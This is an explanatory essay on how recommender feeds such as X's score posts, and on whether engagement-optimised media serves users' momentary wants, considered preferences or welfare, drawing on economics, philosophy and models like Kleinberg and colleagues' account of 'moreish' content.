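# Whose preferences an automated media system should serve: user satisfaction, welfare and manipulation

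## How an automated media system decides what to show

An automated media system is software that selects, ranks or generates what a person (the user) reads, watches or hears. The main example is the recommender system, which fills social network feeds, orders the front pages of news apps and queues the next song or video on streaming services. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, so the user may never say what she is looking for. The company or public body that runs the system (the operator) must give the software a quantity to maximise (the target). On most large platforms, the target is mainly predicted engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

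A target of this kind is a proxy for what people want, and people want things that conflict. Someone may want another video now but wish, on reflection, that she watched fewer. Whether watching is good for her may depend on things she has never considered. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether a media system should serve people's immediate wants, their considered preferences or their welfare, and about when serving immediate wants becomes manipulation. Much of that disagreement depends on what the software does, especially on one short formula.

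### From a large pool to a short list

Most operators keep the design of their feeds confidential. The social network X, formerly Twitter, published much of its code in March 2023 and has added to it since, so its "For You" feed is the best documented, though not necessarily typical. The broad sequence of steps is common across the industry, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes it. The operator first removes items that break its rules. The system then narrows a stock of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that one subject does not fill it.

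On X, candidate posts come from two places, according to the notes published with its code (X, 2026). One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. For all other posts, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second converts each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the largest totals. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) counts roughly 1,500 candidates per request in the 2023 design, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives about 1,700 for the version released in 2025.

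The system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. X's current ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models (LLMs). It uses the user's record of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability that they will like the post, reply to it, repost it, follow or mute its author, or report the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an independent walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The list in X's notes consists entirely of things a user might do, so whether a post is true or worth the user's time matters only if it affects their behaviour.

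### One score, and what a single weight does

The system still has to turn these predictions into one number per post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Actions that signal displeasure, such as blocking or reporting, carry negative weights. Li and Gao report weights from 2023 of 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. If an argument about a local election had a hypothetical 4% chance of a like, 1% chance of a repost and 5% chance of a reply, the sum would be 0.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.05, or 0.705.

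| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election argument | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.705 | 0.280 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Comic clip | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.500 |

With a reply weight of 13.5, the election argument ranks first and the comic clip last. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the reply weight was 5. Changing only that number reverses the order, so the same user, with the same predicted reactions, sees a different feed.

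A negative weight can also change the ranking. JOPR lists a weight of −234 for a report in the August code. If the model gave the comic clip a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reported, and the other two posts no chance, the clip's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.266 and it would drop from first place to last. The weight is large because people report posts very rarely, so a small one would have no noticeable effect. The weights multiply a prediction about one viewer, not a count of what other people have already done, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is a misreading.

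After computing the sum, the system adjusts some scores. In the August code, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent. The system shows 35 posts but picks 50, because a final safety check will remove some.

Li and Gao distinguish forecasting how a user will react, which can be checked against her behaviour, from setting the weights, which is "a judgment made by the platform". Better data will improve the forecasts, but the operator will still have to decide how much a reply should count relative to a like.

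Operators revise that judgment often. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), says Twitter kept the formula separate from its code because the weights needed adjusting so often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public releases, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by early December, when the weight on a like was 0.708. The August figures therefore show the weights at only one point in time. Outsiders also can't see everything that shapes the feed. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in the 2025 code where a live component relied on a model, list or setting that X had left out. The August 2026 release was far larger and included weights, but X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reports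 in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

Designers also choose the form of the formula. Because this one adds its terms together, a high chance of likes can make up for almost no chance of a reply, as it does for the comic clip. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to shrink the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes enlarged it. A rule that held back posts unlikely to draw replies or quotations reduced the advantage substantially. These results come from a simulation that treats a reply as a sign of thought, though replies to election posts may not be thoughtful.

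### Learning from the result

Whatever the user does next is added to her history and changes the next round of predictions. It also becomes training data for the model that serves everyone else. Operators also learn more slowly, through A/B tests, in which they show two versions of the system to randomly chosen groups and keep the one that does better on their chosen measures. For example, the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which concerns TikTok, not X, describes live tests of a new way to find candidates for particular categories of content. Engagement with that content rose by about 4.15 per cent and general engagement by 0.0111 per cent, and the report presents these figures as evidence of real-world impact.

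The resulting record contains the user's responses to what the system showed her, but nothing about items she was never shown and very little about how she would have spent the evening if she had put the phone down.

### Choosing an item and making one

The description so far assumes that other people made the items being shown. Language models already help label and sort those items. Bekavac and Mayer trace Grok, the LLM integrated into X, through moderation, annotation and ranking, and they quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on "merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook and Instagram. A generative system can also write the post or render the clip, which changes the operator's problem.

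A system that selects posts can only choose from those that already exist. With a reply weight of 5, the best of the three posts above scores 0.500, so no arrangement of them can give the user anything that scores higher. A generator could exceed that score by making new posts. It could produce fifty versions of the comic clip with different openings, faces and lengths, score each one for this user, and keep a version with a predicted 0.60 for a like and 0.30 for a repost. At the same weights, that version scores 0.650. The operator could also train the generator on the score itself, so that it produces high-scoring clips on the first attempt.

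The choice of target matters more when a system generates media instead of selecting from what people post. People who post have their own purposes, and even those who chase reach contribute something the formula did not supply, such as a joke or a grievance. A generator trained only on the score is optimised for nothing else. The prediction model also learned from ordinary posts, so a search through endless generated variants will tend to find some that score well because the model is wrong about them. Stray and colleagues discuss the general problem under the name of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to drift away from the thing it measures once consequential decisions depend on it. The point about generated media is an inference from how optimisation works, and measuring the size of the effect would require a trial of a working generated feed.

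### Maya's evening and five possible targets

A hypothetical user, Maya, opens an app of short clips one night and watches for two hours. Now and then the app prompts her to rate a clip, and she rates most of those clips highly. The next week she says she would rather have slept.

An operator could aim at any of five things, and how well her evening went depends on which one. The first is engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the normal course of use that people take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. By that measure, two hours is an excellent result. The second is her reported satisfaction, which was also high, judging by the ratings. The third is her considered preference, meaning what she prefers after thinking it over, away from the temptation of the moment. By that standard, the evening went badly, or at least went on too long.

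Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, is harder to judge. It depends on how she felt at work the next day, and on whether the clips gave her some laughter or company that she was otherwise short of. She could overestimate or underestimate it herself. The fifth possible target is the operator's revenue. Two hours of advertisements bring in money, but more engagement doesn't always mean more revenue. Stray and colleagues note that a subscription service depends on keeping its subscribers, and that platforms funded by advertising often choose the advertisements with a separate system that has its own objective. If Maya deletes the app in disgust a month later, the long evening may have cost the operator more than it earned.

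Maya's ratings and her later remark do not strictly contradict each other, because she rated individual clips but regrets the evening as a whole. A formula like X's has trouble capturing this difference because it adds up predictions about one post at a time, and X's ranking model scores each candidate without reference to the others. The calculation does use her history, but to predict what she will do next. No term in the sum represents the downside of watching a two-hundredth clip at one in the morning, and the clip's score goes up if she is likely to watch it.

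Engagement is the easiest of the five to measure because users produce the data by using the product. Each swipe or pause leaves a record within seconds. Stray and colleagues estimate that behavioural data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than data from surveys, which reach a very small fraction of users, or from raters, who must be paid. With that much data, the operator in the TikTok trial could detect a change in general engagement of about one part in nine thousand. To learn Maya's considered preference, someone has to ask her again on another day or train a model to predict her answer. Welfare is hard to measure because it includes health, relationships and a sense of purpose, which change over months and for many reasons besides an app. Revenue is easy to total but hard to trace back to a single clip.

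Data that are easy to collect also have faults. If older people read more slowly, time spent on an item will overstate how much they liked it. Time spent also depends on whether the item was the first one the user clicked. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute article, was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to ignore how long people linger, since they linger over trash they would never share. By August 2026 X did count it, at 0.004 for each predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds weighed as much as a like predicted with certainty. On an app like Maya's, users do little except watch, so the operator has little else to go on. Using those two hours to judge what she wants means relying on revealed preference, the inference from what a person chose to what she prefers.

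Her case leaves three questions open. The first is whether the system should serve her wish for one more clip, which she had some two hundred times that night, or her wish to have slept, which she voiced once. The second is whether the app, or the people who run it, manipulated her. Nobody lied to her or stopped her from leaving, but the software picked each clip because it predicted that she would stay. The third is whether her later judgement settles the matter. She gave it after the pleasure had faded, perhaps on a morning when she was tired, and in another week she might have answered differently.

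## Does giving people what they choose make them better off?

The usual defence of a personalised feed is that people's choices reveal what they prefer, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. If so, a system that accurately predicts users' choices and offers them what it predicts makes them better off. By this reasoning, Maya's two hours of clips did her good, because she chose to watch each one and nobody made her stay.

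Computer scientists seldom spell out the argument, but much of their work depends on it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe a dominant narrative in which recommender systems estimate users' preferences and use them to find items that are good for those users. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) more explicitly envisions a shift from maximising clicks to maximising welfare, which it calculates from a model of how users choose.

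The argument can fail because a choice may not express a preference, or because satisfying a preference may not make someone's life go better.

### What a choice reveals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only how people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. His main requirement was consistency. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she should not buy coffee at other prices when she could still afford tea. A shopper who meets this requirement reveals a preference for tea.

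Samuelson's proposal did not imply that the shopper enjoys tea more, or that tea is good for her. If preference just means a consistent pattern of choice, then choices reveal preferences by definition, but there is no obvious reason why satisfying preferences should raise welfare. A smoker who buys the same cigarettes every day chooses consistently, even though smoking harms him. If preference instead means a person's judgement that one thing is better than another, the link to welfare is more plausible, but a choice may not reflect that judgement. The defence of personalised feeds needs a single meaning of preference under which choices reveal preferences and satisfying them raises welfare. Most economists never adopted Samuelson's radical proposal, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and the second, psychological meaning now appears to dominate in economics, though philosophers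 still argue about it.

In that psychological sense, many things besides preference affect what people choose. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, notes that someone may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. He also imagines a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but her feed may keep showing her posts about the illness. If she opened a headline about a miracle cure in those two weeks, she did so because she wanted a cure and believed the headline might be true.

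People's choices can also depend on circumstances unrelated to the options. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose between an apple and a chocolate bar for delivery at noon a week later. The workers' choices depended on whether they were asked early or late in the afternoon, although the snacks and delivery time were the same. Such circumstances are common in media apps. When the next clip starts automatically, a user who does nothing is counted as having chosen it, and someone who opens an app at every bus stop may be acting out of habit.

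What a service recommends also has a large effect on what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recommending a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that she will watch it. Some of this increase may come from telling her about a title she would love, and some from putting it where she looks first.

Models that infer preferences from choices have to make assumptions about how the available options affect what people choose. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* relies on an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, which says that the relative odds of choosing between two items stay the same when a third becomes available. Suppose a user is equally likely to pick a comic clip or a news clip, and the system adds a near-copy of the comic clip. The axiom implies that the user is now equally likely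 to pick any of the three, so the news clip's chance falls from a half to a third. In reality, the news clip would probably keep its half, and the two comic clips would split the other half. The paper acknowledges that the axiom may not hold, and calls this a general problem for models of choice.

People may choose sincerely between accurately described options and still end up with something they don't want. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated this with the case of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man has an implanted device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may move the dial up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never move it back. No single step noticeably increases his pain, so each time he prefers to take the money. Eventually he is in such agony that he would give up the whole fortune to return to zero. Maya's evening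 has a similar structure. She watches two hundred clips in two hours, an average of 36 seconds each, and hardly anyone would refuse a funny clip to gain 36 seconds of sleep. A system that satisfied each of those preferences would still leave her with an evening she ranks below going to bed.

One response is to trust choices only where they agree. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, replace the usual revealed preference relation with a stricter one. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This criterion never overrules a choice, and under weak assumptions it cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. But it often gives no answer. It does not rank the apple and the chocolate, because the workers sometimes picked each, or another clip and sleep, if Maya would choose the clip at midnight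 but sleep when planning her week at breakfast. Nor does it settle whether her breakfast choice deserves more weight, which is a question about self-control.

Even if everyone had stable preferences and acted on them, the operator would observe those preferences with error. Haupt (2025) models a population with a majority and a minority taste, which the system can detect only through a noisy signal. When the signal is equally likely to be wrong about either group, consumption becomes more concentrated and welfare more unequal than if the system had perfect information about everyone's taste. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 users like pop, 20 like jazz, and the signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. It will label 14 jazz fans and 24 pop fans as jazz fans. A user with a jazz label is therefore still more likely to prefer pop, so a system designed to be right as often as possible will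 play pop to everyone, including all 20 jazz fans.

### Three theories of welfare

Even if an operator solved these problems and knew exactly what each user preferred, satisfying those preferences might not make people better off. That depends on what welfare is, and philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about it.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Hedonism is the best-known example of what *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* calls mental state theories, in which being well off consists in having certain kinds of experience. To judge Maya's evening, a hedonist would add up her enjoyment of the clips, then subtract any boredom or unease and the misery of the following day. Her high ratings are evidence only of how much she enjoyed the clips. It also matters what she would have felt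 otherwise, since two mildly pleasant hours may have replaced two very pleasant ones.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard challenge to hedonism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance and, once inside, believes they are real. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine supplies only the feeling of having done so. A hedonist can reply that people might refuse because they fear a breakdown or feel they have duties to others outside, and that neither reason shows that life in the tank is worse for the person in it. The disagreement matters for media that offer a sense of company. If Maya feels that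 the host of a late-night channel is her friend, a hedonist will count the warm feeling in full toward her welfare. Anyone persuaded by Nozick will think something is missing, since the host does not know she exists.

Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Defenders of personalised feeds could appeal to this theory, but it does not settle Maya's case, because she wanted both the clips and the sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people believe that satisfying just any preference contributes to well-being. Most proponents restrict the theory to preferences that meet some standard, such as being well informed, and some ask what an ideal adviser would want for the person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that philosophers and economists are justified in relying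 on such versions, but accepts that they face significant conceptual and practical difficulties. An operator who adopted one would have to estimate what Maya would want if she knew how the next day would go, and her swipes at one in the morning are poor evidence of that.

Derek Parfit raised a different problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose you meet a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly want her to recover. Years later, without your knowing, she is cured. Your desire has been fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this makes your own life better. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires about one's own life, although it is difficult to say which desires those are. People use media for many reasons that are not about their own lives. Someone may read a long report on a famine because she thinks citizens ought to know about it, and share it so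 that others will too. Her choice reveals a real preference, and serving it may be good, but it need not benefit her.

The third kind of theory is the objective-list theory, on which some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The list commonly includes friendship, knowledge, health and achievement. On this view, Maya's lost sleep counts against the evening, while anything she learned, and any clip she and a friend laughed about together, counts in its favour. One objection is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list. A feed built on one might also fill Maya's evenings with lectures that bore her, and many people doubt that something can be good for her if she never enjoys it or cares about it.

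In practice the three theories often agree. If Maya barely enjoyed the second hour, wanted to be rested and made mistakes at work the next day, all three imply that the second hour was bad for her. An operator can then conclude that keeping her watching was a mistake without choosing between the theories. They disagree about pleasant illusions, wants that concern other people, and worthwhile things that a person does not care about.

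### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson offer a way to keep using preferences without settling which theory of welfare is right. As Beck sets out their account, people's preferences can be good evidence of what benefits them, even though welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, because people usually know and care more about their own lives than outsiders do. Beck lists three conditions for this evidence to be reliable. The person's preferences must concern her own welfare, be sufficiently based on the relevant facts, and be free of rational flaws, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Even then, they are fallible. Hausman thinks of welfare as a changing structure that combines goods such as friendship, happiness, health and a sense of purpose, and he thinks people have only a limited ability to judge how these fit together in their own lives.

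The conditions help explain why some media choices deserve more trust than others. A woman who wants to relax on a free Friday evening reads a few descriptions and picks a comedy by a director she likes. She is choosing for herself, she knows roughly what she will get, and nothing suggests that her preferences conflict, so her choice is good evidence that the comedy will do her some good. Maya's two-hundredth clip is much weaker evidence that she benefited. She did not know what was in the clip before it began, she may not have noticed the time, and her preferences over the whole evening look like the self-torturer's. A reader who opens the famine report may be well informed and consistent, but her choice is not about her own welfare. All three choices appear as successful recommendations in a log of user behaviour.

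A record of choices may also omit how the act of choosing affects the person. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) observe that the usual economic approach runs into fundamental difficulties when choosing itself affects welfare, through emotions such as guilt, pride and anxiety. Maya could watch the same twenty clips on two evenings, once on a playlist that stops at 11 p.m. and once on a feed where she has to decide after every clip whether to continue. If she feels guilty each time she continues, the second evening is worse for her.

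Some economists hope to correct people's flawed preferences before using them, which is called preference purification. Hausman gives the example of a woman who cares about her health but occasionally binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. It seems uncontroversial to him that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this makes sense only if she has a perfectly rational agent inside her whose wishes are distorted by her psychology, and that no plausible psychological theory supports this. Beck proposes a definition that doesn't need an inner agent. A person's purified preferences are those she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were made coherent with as few changes as possible. The woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. Replacing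 her intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit would make her beliefs and intentions coherent.

Beck acknowledges that several repairs may be equally small, which is a serious difficulty in Maya's case. If she intends to be rested and believes that she must stop watching to be so, she could become coherent either by intending to stop or by giving up the intention to be rested. Coherence alone doesn't favour either, and an operator who profits from her staying has an interest in the second. Beck suggests looking to widely shared beliefs about what is good evidence of welfare, and most people would presumably see Maya's wish to be rested as the better guide. But that brings in a view about what is good for people, which some economists had hoped to avoid by relying on preferences.

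### The case against recommender research

Khosrowi and Beck apply these problems to recommender systems and reach a severe conclusion. They argue that the narrative in which a system estimates preferences and recommends good items accordingly is, if taken seriously, a moral justification. Under it, a system is judged by its consequences for people's welfare, and consequences are ranked by how well they satisfy preferences. Such a justification needs a theory of which preferences matter for welfare and how choices provide information about them.

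Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender research lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that most of it has no explicit theory of welfare-relevant preferences. In their view, researchers instead gesture at old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. They also challenge, on several connected grounds, the idea that recommender systems handle genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all. The topics they list include feedback loops and self-fulfilling predictions, in which a system helps to bring about the behaviour it forecasts. They call for a joint research programme with other disciplines to develop the missing theory.

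The charge concerns the justification for recommender systems, so it could be correct even if most people benefit from them. A team that measures success by clicks and watch time has no independent check on whether its system helps users, because the system was built to produce those same behaviours. An engineer might argue that the field can manage without a theory of welfare, as doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, but those doctors could see whether a patient's fever had gone down.

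A more promising answer is that the theory could be quite modest, since Hausman and McPherson's account requires only agreement about when preferences are good evidence of welfare, not a complete theory of it. Researchers could ask whether users knew what they were getting, whether they were choosing for themselves and whether their choices were consistent, and trust behavioural data to that extent. Some have begun to design systems with similar caution. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which concerns suggestions about where to go and how to get there, warns that systems built on revealed preferences inherit people's biases and may amplify them. It proposes that a recommender should sometimes make no suggestion, or else favour suggestions with a lower risk of leaving the user worse off. A clip app designed on that principle would need to estimate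 Maya's outside option, meaning what she would do if it offered her nothing.

### What personalisation adds at Netflix

There is good reason to think that personalisation often helps people. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, gives everyday examples in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026). He is grateful when a system tells him about a new book on behavioural economics, and he would rather not see anything about hockey, Jell-O or Bach, although plenty of other people would like to. He worries only about systems that exploit people's ignorance or biases.

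Zielnicki and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence about the size of the gain. They wanted to know how much of what people watch on Netflix depends on its recommendations. This is hard to measure because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, and those people might have found them anyway. The team modelled the viewing of about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 titles. The model gives every title a score for each user on each day:

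score = fit with the user's viewing history + bonus for a prominent place on the home page + random variation

The user watches the title with the highest score, or nothing on Netflix if the outside option scores higher. Netflix randomly varies its recommendations to learn from the results, and the team used this variation to separate the fit from the bonus. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of where viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

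The team used the model to simulate other ways of choosing recommendations. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration is a standard index that rises as fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
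| Matrix factorisation, an older method of personalisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier, infers tastes from the pattern of who watched what. The current system gets people to watch more often than any of the alternatives does, and it spreads their viewing much more widely than the two that don't pick at random. The team also compared users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't see it recommended. About 51 per cent of the difference in viewing exists because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42 per cent exists because those users respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would, and only 7 per cent comes from the effect a recommendation has on anyone. Titles of middling popularity gain the most. These results are roughly what we would expect if the system were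 helping people find things that suit them.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the 16, 12 and 4 per cent figures. They come from simulations, and the model assumes that a prominent place adds the same bonus to a title's score for every user. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. But the authors think they may have underestimated the losses, since users would probably trust the recommendations less if they got worse.

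The paper makes no precise claims about users' welfare, though it suggests that longer subscriptions should reflect some benefit to them. But the bonus in the model combines different ways in which a recommendation can work. It may tell a user about a film she did not know existed, or suggest that a film she had overlooked would suit her. It could also catch her eye when she was about to turn off the television. Each would raise the chance of watching, and the model cannot separate these effects, although they have very different implications for her welfare. The model also gives the outside option the same average score for everyone on every day, so it does not distinguish between watching Netflix instead of being bored and watching it instead of sleeping.

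Their restraint supports Khosrowi and Beck's point, since a careful measurement of engagement didn't settle whether users were better off. Still, inferring welfare from engagement is easier to justify for Netflix than for Maya's app. A person choosing a film usually has a description to go on and commits to one thing for an hour or two, and she decides whether to keep paying when she isn't in the middle of watching. This brings her closer to Hausman and McPherson's conditions, though people also keep subscriptions they have forgotten about.

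### Standards in place of preferences

Khosrowi and Beck want a better theory of which preferences matter, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the foundation at all. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, they find assumptions similar to those behind recommender feeds. Alignment researchers assume that people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. They hold that rational people and machines maximise expected utility, an average of how much one prefers each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. They conclude that an AI system should do as much as possible to satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language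 models, depends on the idea that a single numerical score can represent what people prefer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object that preferences leave out much of what people value. Many evaluative words describe a thing as well as judging it, which philosophers call having thick content. Maya might call a clip cruel, silly, or a waste of an evening, and each complaint calls for a different response. A ranking records only that she put the clip below something else. People may also hold values that they cannot measure on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A formula like X's always produces a number, so it will rank a friend's bad news against a comic clip even if the user has no view on how they compare.

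They also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Someone who wants to see a neighbour humiliated can be as consistent as someone who wants to learn Italian. If a system aims only to satisfy preferences, nothing in that aim distinguishes the two.

They propose instead aligning AI systems with standards that suit each system's role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Applied to media, this would presumably mean that a news feed should meet something like the standards of a good editor, who considers what readers want but does not judge her work only by how long they keep reading. A music service might be closer to a knowledgeable friend.

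Negotiated standards would still depend on preferences, because the people negotiating would bring their own views of what they want from a news feed. Someone would also have to decide who takes part and how to settle disagreements. Stray and colleagues similarly argue that no method of combining preferences, including voting, is neutral, because designers still have to choose what people will vote on. Negotiation would at least let people say, while they are not scrolling, what they want a feed to do. An operator would still need to find out whether the feed met the standards, partly by looking at what its users chose.

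## Momentary wants and considered preferences

Each of Maya's swipes expressed a momentary want, which is what she was inclined to choose just then. Her remark a week later sounds like a considered preference. When the two rank the same options in opposite orders, an operator who serves one acts against the other.

### What counts as a conflict

People often wish they had chosen differently, but not every such wish reveals a conflict of this kind. Some people have simply changed their minds. A man who watches a chess channel all winter and is tired of it by April had no opposing preference in January, so the system only has to adjust as his interests change. Others lacked information. A reader who opens an article because the headline promises news of her old school, and finds an advertisement, would not have opened it had she known. An honest headline would have solved her problem but might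 not have solved Maya's, since Maya could know exactly how tired she would be and still want another clip.

Mild guilt is harder to distinguish from a considered preference. Many people say they watch too much, but someone who would not give up a single evening's viewing to change the habit may prefer, all things considered, to go on watching. A useful test is whether she would act in advance to limit her viewing, even if she had to give something up. Suppose that at breakfast Maya sets the app to lock at eleven that night, and then tries to get round the lock. She has opposing preferences about the same evening, based on much the same information. Setting a limit probably shows that someone wants to watch less, but the lack of a limit is weaker evidence that she is content, because she may overestimate her willpower or know that the lock is easy to dismiss.

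### Why a longer session is ambiguous

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how such a conflict can mislead even a well-meaning operator. They assume the operator wants only to make users better off but can see only how long users stay. They compare the operator to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

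The model divides the user into a planning self, who cares about the whole evening, and an impulsive self, who reacts only to the item on the screen. In an app like Maya's, each clip has some average value to the planning self for as long as she still wants to be there. After each clip she wants more with probability q, so she wants 1/(1 − q) clips on average. Once she has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to her. Watching each clip also means giving up the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with the time.

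Each clip has probability p of appealing to the user's impulsive self. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next clip without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the planning self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content and q its span.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to watch, and gains the value minus the cost of each clip. In the second, she has had enough but has not stopped, and she loses the cost of each clip until one fails to appeal to her impulsive self. The second phase lasts p/(1 − p) clips on average. Adding the two phases gives:

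net gain = (value − cost)/(1 − q) − cost × p/(1 − p)

clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Before she opens the app, the planning self anticipates both phases and stays away if she expects a net loss. The table applies these formulas to five hypothetical feeds, in which each clip has a value of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Feed | Clips she wants | Moreishness p | Clips watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
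| A: the starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B: interesting for longer | 19 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| C: harder to stop | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| D: harder still | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| E: slightly harder than D | 10 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

If an operator tested B and C against A, both would lengthen sessions from 10 clips to 19. But B nearly doubles what the user gains, while C nearly halves it. If the operator treated the longer sessions as a success and kept moving in the direction of C, it would reach D, where the user watches 29 clips and gains almost nothing. One more small step, to E, would make her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the user gains nothing from the feed with the longest sessions. In their model, this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

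This result does not depend on the operator's revenue. The same mistake would occur if a charity ran the feed and judged it by session length, or if a browser plug-in reordered posts for the user's benefit using only her past behaviour.

What makes a clip hard to leave may also make it good, as a comedian's timing does, so an operator should not necessarily make everything as easy to leave as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which value rises along with moreishness. If a clip in feed A is worth 3 + p instead of 3, the user's net gain climbs from 20 to almost 25 as p rises from 0 to about 0.68, although by then she is watching about two more clips than she wants. After that the gain falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.97 and she is watching nearly 40 clips. Longer sessions are therefore a good sign only until p reaches about 0.68.

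Sessions can also lengthen without any impulsive choices, when content takes longer to give users what they want. Raghavan's (2022) plain-language summary, which has the same title, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would give her what she needs in a few minutes. If the system offers her a series of confusing ones instead, she will stay longer and gain less, even though her planning self makes every decision. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value.

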